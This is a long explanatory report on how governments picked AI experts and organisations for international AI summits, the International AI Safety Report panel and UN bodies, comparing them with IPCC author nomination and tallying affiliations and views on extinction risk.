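# How governments chose which AI experts to put forward at international summits and the United Nations

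## Who chooses the experts at an international AI meeting

Since 2023, governments have held international meetings on artificial intelligence, some at summits hosted by individual countries and some at the United Nations. Scientists take part in nearly all of them. They chair reports, sit on panels, brief diplomats and give keynotes, and someone, usually a government, chooses the scientist for each role.

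The decision has political weight. AI researchers disagree sharply about how dangerous the technology is, and many of them work for companies that governments want to see succeed. A government might favour experts from its own companies and universities, or experts who share its priorities. And since the summits began as meetings about safety and later turned towards investment, the guest lists may have shifted with the subject. The main forums, in order:

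- 2023 to 2025: meetings of the UN Security Council on AI, New York. The member state presiding that month runs the meeting.
- October 2023: the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 experts by the count in *Generative AI and the transformation of Work in Latin America* (2025). The UN Secretary-General convened it.
- November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, England. Host: the United Kingdom.
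- From November 2023: the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report from here on), which the UK commissioned at Bletchley and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.
- May 2024: AI Seoul Summit. Hosts: South Korea and the UK.
- February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris. Host: France.
- February 2026: the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed.
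- February 2026: AI Impact Summit, New Delhi. Host: India.
- 2027: the next summit, Geneva. Host: Switzerland.

Hosts dropped the word "safety" from the summit titles after Bletchley, whose declared subject was "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A host uses a safety framing when it presents its meeting as mainly about preventing harm, including catastrophic harm, and a competitiveness framing when it presents the meeting as mainly about investment, adoption and the country's position in the AI industry. Hosts that use a competitiveness framing often have a national champion to show, meaning a company or institution that the government promotes as the country's leading entrant in AI.

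### The routes in

Most people attend a summit because the host invited them. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) write in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from just before the Paris summit, that the host has "typically held the prerogative to determine participation" and that each summit's main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. They were well placed to know this because organisers of the earlier summits came to the workshop behind the memo, and Bengio is one of the memo's 30 authors. But they write about countries and companies, and hardly at all about individual scientists. Hosts probably pick the scientists too. This is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since the summits had no permanent secretariat that could have done it.

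Hosts have used this freedom very differently. Britain invited 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley, while France expected more than 90 countries in Paris. Velasco and colleagues list a "risk of perceived favouritism" among the drawbacks of host-driven selection. A host normally publishes a programme and a list of participants, sometimes with organisations only, but it does not publish the names it considered and dropped. When a host invites a company or a university, that organisation picks the person it sends, and this choice is even less visible.

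Governments nominate people to the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Over 30 countries and international organisations have done so, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Each government decides whom to nominate, and the public learns the nominee's name and institution but usually not how the ministry chose them. Britain appointed Bengio as chair. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that Britain alone set the procedures and gave the chair full editorial control.

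In an open call, anyone qualified may apply, and an official body makes the final choice. The UN filled its scientific panel this way, with the Secretary-General recommending names to the General Assembly. An open call tends to leave more of a public record, including the selection criteria, the number of applicants and the final list. However, the shortlisting, which eliminates nearly all the candidates, is still done in private.

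The presidency of the Security Council rotates monthly among its 15 members. The president plans the month's meetings and proposes the outside speakers, called briefers. The Council as a whole formally invites them under a rule that covers people it considers competent to supply information, and other members can object. The meeting record includes each briefer's name, affiliation and full statement, but rarely the president's reason for choosing them.

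A host can also hand a programme over to a university or a committee. France did so with the scientific conference before the Paris summit, which was run by the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. The committee then chooses the speakers, and the government influences the selection indirectly, through its choice of committee. These programmes are usually published with a full list of speakers, which is good evidence of the committee's preferences but only weak evidence of the government's.

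### The dispute over extinction-risk warnings

An extinction-risk warning is a public statement by an expert that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In May 2023, six months before Bletchley, many prominent AI scientists signed the best-known one, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts). The three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, disagreed about the risk. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" that June (Taylor, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, 2023). Three years later he was still not worried "at all" (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann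 LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not unreasonable, according to a report on a Chinese news site (董, *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*). Other researchers' views fall between these two. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, 1,321 people estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5 percent and the mean as 16.2 percent. A host can therefore find a scientist of the highest standing for either view, and the audience will take the choice as a sign of which view the host finds respectable. Inviting "the mainstream" does not avoid this problem. Even a choice on technical grounds can tilt a panel, because in the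 2025 survey the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

### What governments do when they nominate climate scientists

Most of the useful research on how governments select scientific advisers concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. In each country, an office called the national focal point, often in a ministry, collects candidates and sends names to the IPCC. The IPCC's Bureau, the group of scientists who lead the assessment, then chooses the authors. For the sixth assessment, it chose 721 authors from 2,858 nominees. For the seventh, the IPCC reported 664 authors from more than 3,771 nominees.

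The national stage of IPCC author selection is the one that resembles AI nominations, and outsiders see less of it. Hannah Hughes's book chapter *The Order of Scientific Assessment* uses interviews and IPCC documents to describe how this stage worked in Britain. In the early years, many British nominees were scientists the environment department already knew from its own research contracts, and they came from a few centres. Later, the government advertised for applicants. For the fifth assessment, 154 people applied, a small panel reviewed them, and the government forwarded all of them. Of the 63 British authors the IPCC then selected, 32 came from five institutions, with the most from the Met Office's Hadley Centre.

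Britain had screened nobody out, but the seats still went to the traditional centres, because a country's recognised experts tend to work there. A list full of a country's leading laboratories therefore does not by itself show that the government was pushing its own institutions, since the same list would result without favouritism.

Countries with less research capacity have supplied few authors to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why* (Kandlikar and Zerriffi, 2011) counted 4,394 authors by country across the first four IPCC assessments. More than three quarters were European or North American, and 45 percent of countries had never had an author. National income per head, population, English and levels of higher education all helped to predict a country's count. Some countries were missing partly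 because they had nominated nobody. In an IPCC survey that Hughes cites, half of the focal points in developing and transition countries had made no nominations for the fourth assessment, against fewer than one in ten in developed countries. Only 38 of 194 countries replied, and those that didn't had probably nominated even fewer people.

Politics also affects who is chosen, though the evidence for this is thinner. Scientists from developing countries complained to a 2010 review that political considerations could outweigh qualifications. Adam Standring, in a chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's *Participation* (2022), writes that national selection can raise the question of whether an expert is likely to agree with government policy, but the research he cites for this concerns the UN's biodiversity panel. Some nominations happen almost by chance. One IPCC author told the interviewers for *Science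 for implementation* that an environment minister, after hearing the author present, declared "this is the only presentation I understood" and wanted people like that in the IPCC.

What does a government gain from having its own experts on a panel? Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, measured one possible benefit. They took the comments that governments submitted on the draft summary of the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions, and matched each comment to the authors responsible for that passage. This left 3,646 usable comments. They then compared how often the authors changed the text as asked, allowing for differences between countries and between passages. With no academic authors from the commenting country on the relevant team, the predicted chance of acceptance was 0.43. With about a third of the team from that country,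 it was 0.63. (The raw acceptance rate was only 31 percent, so the gap between the two figures means more than their level.)

The effect was strongest for university academics. Authors from ministries, companies and other bodies outside research showed no clear effect, the opposite of what one would expect if governments were giving orders. Crippa and Bayer think career incentives explain this, because academics depend on their home government for research money and prestigious appointments. They also surveyed 225 IPCC authors. An experiment within the survey randomly varied which government a comment supposedly came from, and this made no difference. They think this is because each decision in the experiment could be traced to one person, whereas real author teams decide together and can point to the underlying report. They may be right, but the findings would also make sense if governments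 simply write better comments on passages where their own scientists can advise them.

Holding an academic post does not prove that an expert is independent of the government that nominated them. Governments nominate far more people to the IPCC than can serve, and someone else chooses among them. AI meetings mostly lack this step. A country's nominee to the Safety Report's panel faces no comparable competition, and a summit keynote speaker needs only the host's approval.

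### A tally for comparing the cases

A chosen expert's employer and past statements about extinction are usually public. Counting both the same way for every meeting makes the meetings comparable.

The first count covers every expert or organisation on a list and sorts them by kind of institution: company, university or research institute, government ministry or agency, international organisation, or civil society group. The kind of institution can vary widely among government nominees. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition of the Safety Report, Japan's nominee came from Sony, France's from the government's General Directorate of Enterprises and India's from the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras. Sorting them by nationality would reveal little, since governments mostly nominate from their own country. Germany's nominee came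 from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which counts as a research institute because its work is research, although it has companies among its shareholders. The count sorts people with several jobs by the affiliation that comes first on the official list.

The second count covers only named keynote speakers and briefers. It records whether, before the meeting, they had publicly warned of extinction risk, rejected such warnings, or taken no clear position. Signing the May 2023 statement counts as a warning, and LeCun's remarks of June 2023 count as a rejection. Concern about bias, fake videos or lost jobs counts as neither. Statements made after the meeting don't count, because the host could not have known of them.

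The tally has weaknesses. Where a list gives only organisations, the first count still works, but the list does not show which scientist attended or what that scientist believed. Governments rarely publish their reasons, so motives must be inferred from indirect evidence such as the criteria in a call or the framing of the event. Agreement between an expert and a host does not show that the host chose the expert for agreeing. By the summer of 2023 Bengio had a Turing Award, was among the most cited computer scientists in the world, and had signed the extinction statement. A British government planning a safety summit could have wanted him for any of these reasons, and the tally would look the same. Cases are more informative when a host invites someone whose known view conflicts with the host's own framing, or passes over an obvious candidate.

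## The guest list at Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first of the summits in June 2023. In August, less than three months before it opened, his government appointed Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as the Prime Minister's Representatives to lead the preparations. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people start technology companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research. Black was a fellow at Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government and had been a deputy national security adviser and Britain's negotiator at the G7 and G20. Their task, according to the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*, was "rallying leading AI nations, companies and experts".

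### A hundred places

Clifford announced in a post on X, quoted by the technology news site DIGIT, that about 100 people would attend, "roughly split" between cabinet ministers, chief executives of companies at the frontier, academics, and representatives of international civil society. He said numbers were limited because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*. Many startups and investors had asked to come, but he said the only companies with places would be those "building the most powerful models". He denied that this was meant to "pull up the drawbridge" behind the big developers, and said the aim was to scrutinise them.

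The choice of subject narrowed the pool of possible guests as much as the cap did. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named two risks for discussion. One was misuse, such as a terrorist getting help from AI with a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, in which advanced systems no longer act in line with human intentions. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and to domestic policy. It planned to invite countries, academics, companies and civil society representatives "who have already done thinking in this area".

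That phrase is the closest thing to a published criterion. It is loose, but it still affected who was invited. A researcher who has spent ten years studying bias in hiring software has thought a great deal about AI, but not about either of the two risks. In 2023 the people who had thought about loss of control were a fairly small community, and many knew each other.

A week after the summit, Clifford gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee alongside Emran Mian, the senior official for digital technology in the department that ran the event. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023), contains the fullest official account of the invitations, though it gives little detail. Mian said that deciding which countries to invite, and which campaign groups, academics and universities should join the companies, was a matter of judgement. He did not describe any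 scoring or application process. He said the same wish for outside expertise had led the government to bring in Clifford, and to bring in the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair its Frontier AI Taskforce, a new unit for testing AI models. Hogarth then built an advisory board, through which the department "got to know" Bengio, whom it later chose to chair the Safety Report. Recruiting through acquaintances is quick, which must have mattered with so little time.

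Clifford told the committee that Britain invited nine developers to a separate session on the second day with Sunak and a group of "like-minded" governments. Britain in effect filled seven of these seats, the most valuable ones offered to industry, from an American list. The seven companies had agreed voluntary safety commitments with the White House that summer: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Britain added Elon Musk's AI company and Mistral, a young French company chosen for its work on open-source models.

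The organisers were reluctant to say who was coming. About two weeks before the summit, the campaigning non-profit The Citizens asked for the names, and the department replied that not confirming attendees was "entirely normal for summits of this nature", as Byline Times (2023) reported. By the eve of the summit the government had published a list, but it named only the organisations that had accepted, not individuals. When an MP asked in November for the invitation list as well, the minister described the kinds of people who had attended, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Two months later an MP asked for individual names, and the same minister promised a more detailed list "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024).

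### The published list

The UK government listed 46 bodies under academia and civil society, 40 under industry, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral organisations. A few are in odd places. ARIA is a government agency, the African Commission on Human and People's Rights is an international body, and Cohere for AI was the research arm of a company that appears separately among the industry guests. With those three moved, the 120 entries sort like this:

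| Kind of institution | Entries | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies and industry bodies | 41 | OpenAI, Tencent, techUK |
| Governments and government agencies | 28 | Kenya, United States, ARIA |
| Universities, research institutes and academies | 25 | Stanford, Mila, Royal Society |
| Civil society groups, think tanks and funders | 18 | AI Now Institute, RAND, Open Philanthropy |
| International organisations | 8 | OECD, UNESCO |

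Distinguishing research institutes from think tanks is a matter of judgement, and someone else might classify four or five entries differently. The entries also don't correspond one-to-one with people. Meta has one entry but sent at least two people. The computer scientist Deborah Raji gave both the University of California, Berkeley and the Mozilla Foundation as her affiliations, and each has its own entry. So do Mila and the Université de Montréal, and Bengio belonged to both.

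Companies made up about a third of the entries, more than the quarter that Clifford's four-way split would have given them. The first-day list has 40 industry names, though only nine developers were close enough to the frontier for the second day. Salesforce, Sony, the German defence startup Helsing and the security firm Trail of Bits are hard to describe as building the most powerful models. Some of the others had an obvious reason to be there, such as Nvidia, which makes the chips, but the organisers had clearly relaxed the rule that Clifford announced. In *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*, UKTN counted 34 technology companies among the 40, 18 of them large established firms. Half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States.

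The list includes no trade unions. Of the 46 academic and civil society bodies, only six are clearly from outside Europe and North America: the African Commission, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI in Beijing, the National University of Cordoba in Argentina, the National University of Singapore, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

### The complaint about companies and extinction

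Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, Privacy International and union federations from Europe and America signed. The signatories objected that a few large companies dominated the event and that the "communities and workers most affected by AI" had little part in it (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They also thought the agenda gave too much attention to speculation about existential risk when people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms.

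Some of the signatories had until recently been official advisers. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* named Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning. Lawrence had been interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's advisory board, which the government closed that September. When the committee's chair asked Mian why, he replied that the members' terms had ended. The chair pointed out that it is normal to replace people whose terms end. Ministers went into the summit without the data ethics board but with a new one advising them on frontier AI.

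Another complaint in the press concerned effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. An influential part of the movement treats preventing human extinction, including extinction caused by AI, as one of the most important causes. The movement's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which draws on the fortune of a Facebook co-founder. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices (Lazzaro 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). According to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Politico had traced a similar influence in Britain.

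The British version of the charge appeared in detail in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by The Citizens. Much of it is about who had once received money from whom, and some of that is remote from the summit. Two of the findings bear on the invitations:

- Paul Christiano, who was part of the taskforce, ran the Alignment Research Center, which was one of the government's technical partners for the summit and had a place on the list. He had earlier been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.
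- Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of the founders of DeepMind, had invested in Clifford's company. Google DeepMind had a place, and so did Inflection, the company that Suleyman had since started.

The investment was a conflict of interest, because Clifford was helping to choose guests who included his own investors. It probably didn't change the guest list, since any list of frontier developers in 2023 would have included DeepMind, and Inflection was one of the seven companies on the White House's list. The link to the Alignment Research Center is more likely to have mattered, because the Center was small and a government without contacts in that community might well have overlooked it.

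### How many of the guests were worried about extinction?

Seven of the 46 academic and civil society bodies worked mainly on extreme risks from AI, or funded such work:

- the Alignment Research Center, which tested whether models could act autonomously in dangerous ways
- the Centre for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement of May 2023
- the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank on extreme risks
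- the Centre for the Governance of AI, in Oxford
- Concordia AI, in Beijing
- the Future of Life Institute, which had called that spring for a pause in training the largest models
- Open Philanthropy, which had funded several of the others.

RAND could arguably be counted as an eighth. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* repeats Politico's description of RAND's chief executive as a well-known effective altruist, although most of RAND's work has nothing to do with AI.

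Critics of the frontier focus had about as many entries, with seven bodies on the list. Six of them signed a joint statement by civil society participants, AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, which asked governments to put regulation first and to deal with the harms that existing systems already cause. The six were the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, the Algorithmic Justice League, which is known for exposing errors in facial recognition, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Real ML and Responsible AI UK. The Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director had already dismissed "frontier model" that July as "an undefinable moving-target term", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The seventh, Mozilla, had signed the open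 letter to Sunak, as had AI Now.

The remaining entries are mostly universities and general think tanks. The joint statement on present harms gives a little evidence of their views, because five people signed it individually: Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Camille François of Columbia, Chinasa Okolo of Brookings, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, and Raji of Berkeley and Mozilla. But Berkeley is also the university of Stuart Russell, one of the best-known scientists to warn of extinction, so a single entry on the list can cover people with opposite opinions.

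The government argued that the press had largely invented the two camps. Mian told the committee that the divide between civil society groups focused on present-day risks and technical organisations focused on existential ones had been "massively oversold", and that the guest list did not favour either kind. He was right about the civil society groups on the list. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience even signed the joint statement alongside AI Now, which would have been unlikely if the camps were as far apart as the coverage suggested.

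Clifford made a similar case about the agenda. He said he rejected the split between long-term and short-term risks, and that one session had opened with a demonstration of bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class. Yet he also told the MPs that the summit had focused on safety "and in particular on catastrophic risk". The open letter's complaint about the subject therefore stands regardless of who attended, because a critic invited to a meeting about loss of control would still have to spend most of it on that subject.

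The extinction warning had weightier supporters among the companies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the May statement, and two smaller guests on the industry list, Apollo Research and Conjecture, worked on the control of advanced systems. Meta, the main exception, sent LeCun and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to put the optimistic case, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that account after attending the first day. He thought that the "doomers" dominated some discussions but by no means all, and that a wide range of expert views was present. LeCun's presence is weak evidence about British preferences, since Meta presumably chose him.

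The session chairs are better evidence, because the host picked them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) names the chairs of the eight roundtables on the first day. Four were ministers or officials, from Canada, Singapore and Britain. The others were Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Schaake, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI (a non-profit founded by large technology companies) and Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Zeng had signed the extinction statement. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who chaired the session on AI's effects on society, signed the joint statement on present harms. Singapore's minister for communications chaired the session on loss of control, though a government set on promoting the extinction warning had many more of its signatories to choose from.

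The complaint about companies is better supported than the one about extinction. Companies and industry bodies had more than twice as many entries on the guest list as civil society groups, and the imbalance grew on the second day. Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, attended both days and told the assembled leaders and executives on the second that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room today" (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). Clifford denied that the companies had captured the process, arguing that firms building unusually powerful systems should face unusual scrutiny. That is a good reason to invite OpenAI, but it does not justify leaving out the unions or explain why Salesforce was invited.

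For people without a place at the summit, the government ran or supported 24 side events, many with partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. It said that hundreds of people and organisations had taken part. The events covered the broader subjects, including jobs and bias, that the summit had mostly set aside.

### British companies and institutions

British bodies had nine of the 40 industry entries:

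- Google DeepMind, in London but American-owned
- the chip designers ARM and Graphcore
- the cybersecurity firm Darktrace
- Faculty AI, which builds AI systems for clients
- Stability AI, a developer of open models
- Apollo Research and Conjecture
- techUK, the industry's trade body.

British institutions also had 13 of the 46 academic and civil society entries. Three were from Oxford University, with the university, the Oxford Internet Institute and the Blavatnik School listed separately. The other ten were the universities of Birmingham and Liverpool John Moores, the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, Responsible AI UK, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARIA, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

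Britain had about a quarter of the non-governmental places. That is a lot for one country, though hosts usually do well at their own events, and local guests are easy to invite at short notice. Places also went to institutions with ties to the organisers: ARIA, which Clifford chaired; the Blavatnik School, where Black was a fellow; and all four of the bodies that first partnered with the government on the side events. Each was a reasonable choice, and Martin alone would justify the Blavatnik School's place, but the list suggests that institutions already working with the government found it easier to get in.

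Britain's choice of companies for the second day, when seats were scarcest, is hard to call favouritism towards British firms. DeepMind was the obvious national champion. Clifford told the committee that Britain was the only country outside the United States with a world-leading frontier AI company, by which he meant DeepMind, and he later told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that having it had given British politicians access to people like Hassabis. But DeepMind's parent, Google, was already one of the White House seven. With room for a company to represent open-source models, Britain chose Mistral from France over Stability AI from London. The choice may have been diplomatic, since France was to host a later summit, or the organisers may have thought Mistral was the stronger company.

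### The invitation to China

Sunak's most contested invitation went to China. Clifford told ChinaTalk that the government had decided early on that an international conversation about governing AI would not be credible without at least inviting the Chinese. He and others from the summit team went to Beijing, where they tried to assemble guests from China's government, companies and universities. He had expected resistance but found it more like "pushing on an open door".

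Members of Sunak's own Conservative Party objected to his invitation to China. The former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to him that she was "deeply disturbed" by it and asked him to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said that the government's stance "smells of appeasement". But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher line on China, called the invitation "broadly good news", despite the risk that the Chinese would see what everyone else was doing and then go their own way. Sunak answered that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

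He still limited China's invitation. Forrest and Devlin reported before the event that Chinese officials would attend only the first day. Clifford later told the committee that the second day had two tracks, and that China took part in the one for ministers from all 28 countries, chaired by Donelan, the technology secretary, but not in Sunak's session with the companies on safety testing. Clifford said this had always been the plan, because the session was for governments with shared values and long-standing security cooperation, and because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets.

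Four Chinese organisations joined the Chinese government on the list: Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI. Clifford told ChinaTalk that China had been "very keen for its academics to attend", along with some of its companies, which the British had not taken for granted. The summit's focus on AI risk seems to have helped. At the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, he heard a presentation on AI risk that covered models copying themselves and the danger of chemical and biological weapons. The list of risks struck him as extremely similar to one in a post on an effective altruism forum. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, was less surprised, and thought the Chinese discussion derived from the Western one.

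A scientist like Zeng suited both governments. Britain got a respected Chinese researcher who took catastrophic risk seriously and could chair a session on unpredictable advances in AI. China got a prominent role for a member of its state academy at a meeting where Chinese officials were excluded from the talks on testing. Clifford did not say which side first proposed Zeng.

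## The chair and government nominees of the International AI Safety Report

Three months after the Bletchley summit, the Chinese government chose Yi Zeng again, this time as its nominee to the panel that advises on the International AI Safety Report. Twenty-nine other countries each had a nominee too. The chair holds nearly all the power, and Britain alone chose the first one.

### How Britain chose Bengio

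Britain announced Bengio's appointment on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at the summit had agreed to support a report, and Britain, as host, had commissioned Bengio to chair it. The announcement did not mention a competition or any other candidate. In a UK government press release the following year, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, referred to the time "when I commissioned Professor Bengio".

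Officials already knew Bengio from the advisory board of Hogarth's taskforce. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named the board's first seven members that September, eight weeks before the summit. Three worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Another was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The only AI researchers were Bengio and Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center. Clifford was the board's vice-chair, so he served with Bengio while preparing the summit.

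Clifford gave his reasons to MPs a week after the summit, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He called Bengio "arguably the godfather of AI" and counted persuading him as an achievement for the UK. He also needed someone who would work fast, because the next summit was about six months away and he worried that the UN's new advisory body would take too long to be useful by then. He said Bengio "saw the urgency and felt able to commit" to finishing in time.

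Clifford seems to have meant the timetable when he spoke of urgency, since an MP had just asked him whether a report that 28 people had to agree on would be out of date when it appeared. Even so, the criterion probably favored scientists on one side of the extinction dispute, because those who think advanced AI might kill everyone have more reason to give up six months for such a report than those who find the idea ridiculous.

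Bengio's views were already well known, and Britain must have been aware of them when it appointed him. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, as recounted in *Doom Inc* (2023), a critical investigation by the Canadian news site The Logic. In May he signed the extinction statement, on which the Center for AI Safety lists him second, after Hinton. In October, shortly before the summit, he was first author of *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper he wrote with Hinton and many other researchers.

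### The rules of February 2024

Britain published the rules for the report on 1 February 2024, the same day as the names of the nominees. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the rules as agreed by the chair and the panel. Pouget and colleagues had written that Britain set them alone. Both accounts could be true, but if Britain announced the panel and the rules together, the panel probably did little of the drafting.

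The process set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) begins with a chair already in place. There is no procedure for appointing one or for removing one. From there it runs as follows:

1. The chair decides the scope of the report, after taking the panel's advice.
2. The chair appoints the writers. The secretariat, which Britain provides, handles the recruitment and can suggest names, but the chair has the last word.
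3. The chair appoints senior advisers, who guide the writers.
4. Each government nominates one person to the Expert Advisory Panel. The only condition is that the nomination comes from the government.
5. The panel meets at least twice, with the chair presiding, and comments on drafts. The secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits.
6. If panel members disagree, the chair and the secretariat look for a consensus. If they don't find one, the chair decides.
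7. The panel sees a near-final version. Members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

A government nominee can comment, argue and dissent in print, but cannot block any of the text. The chair decides what the report covers, who writes it and what the final text says.

Clifford had given the MPs a different account in November, saying that the panel would supply the scientific expertise and a small secretariat of non-experts would "physically type the report". A government that relied on his description would have thought its nominee would help write the report. He may have been simplifying, since Britain's announcement six days before he spoke had already provided for a separate group of leading academics.

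The UK government's press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, named the IPCC as an inspiration, but the two processes for selecting experts differ greatly. Government nominees to the IPCC can become authors, while for the Safety Report governments nominate only reviewers and the chair chooses the authors.

Nominees have made little use of their right to dissent. The "Differing views" page of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) has notes from one person, Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He thought the general tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for more on education, democratic processes and human rights. The other 31 nominees may have been content with the text. They may also have had little time, because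 the whole interim report took six months, and formally objecting is an unusual step for someone who was asked only for advice.

The contributors to the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) show how much the power of appointment matters. Governments and international organisations nominated 33 of the 96. Bengio was himself a contributor, and he appointed the remaining 62.

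Some of them had ties to Bengio. Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead, worked at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, and had co-written the October 2023 paper. At least four of the senior advisers had also co-written it: Hinton, Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang. Mila also shares the secretariat with Britain's AI Safety Institute, the successor to the taskforce. Christiano, from the taskforce's board, was a senior adviser to the interim report before he joined the American government.

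Bengio also appointed people from the other side of the argument at Bletchley. Four of the five participants who had signed the joint statement on present harms as individuals joined the Safety Report. Chinasa Okolo and Deborah Raji were writers, and Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake were senior advisers.

### Whom the governments nominated

Seats on the panel followed Britain's invitations to Bletchley, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of members, dated 4 July 2025. A government that Britain had left out in 2023 could not nominate anyone two years later. (New Zealand has a seat although it does not appear among the countries represented at the summit.) The 30 national seats sort like this:

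| Post held by the nominee | Seats | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving official | 15 | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
| Academic | 5 | Brazil, Chile, China, India, South Korea |
| Head of a state-backed institute | 4 | Germany, Indonesia, Rwanda, Spain |
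| Member of a body that advises the government | 2 | Netherlands, Ukraine |
| Company executive | 2 | Japan, Mexico |
| Vacant | 2 | Australia, Philippines |

The EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of their own staff.

A few of these entries could be classified differently. Seoighe works for Ireland's research funding agency, which is quite different from a ministry, and Zeng works for a state academy. The institutes also differ in how much state backing they have.

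This section counts South Korea's nominee, Kyoung Mu Lee, as an academic, although the July 2025 list calls him "Technical Adviser to the Honourable Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy". That is word for word the title of Nigeria's nominee, and somebody probably copied it from the Nigerian entry. The interim report and the full report of January 2025 both list Lee in the department of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University, and the Korean minister who wrote a foreword to the interim report headed a ministry with a different name.

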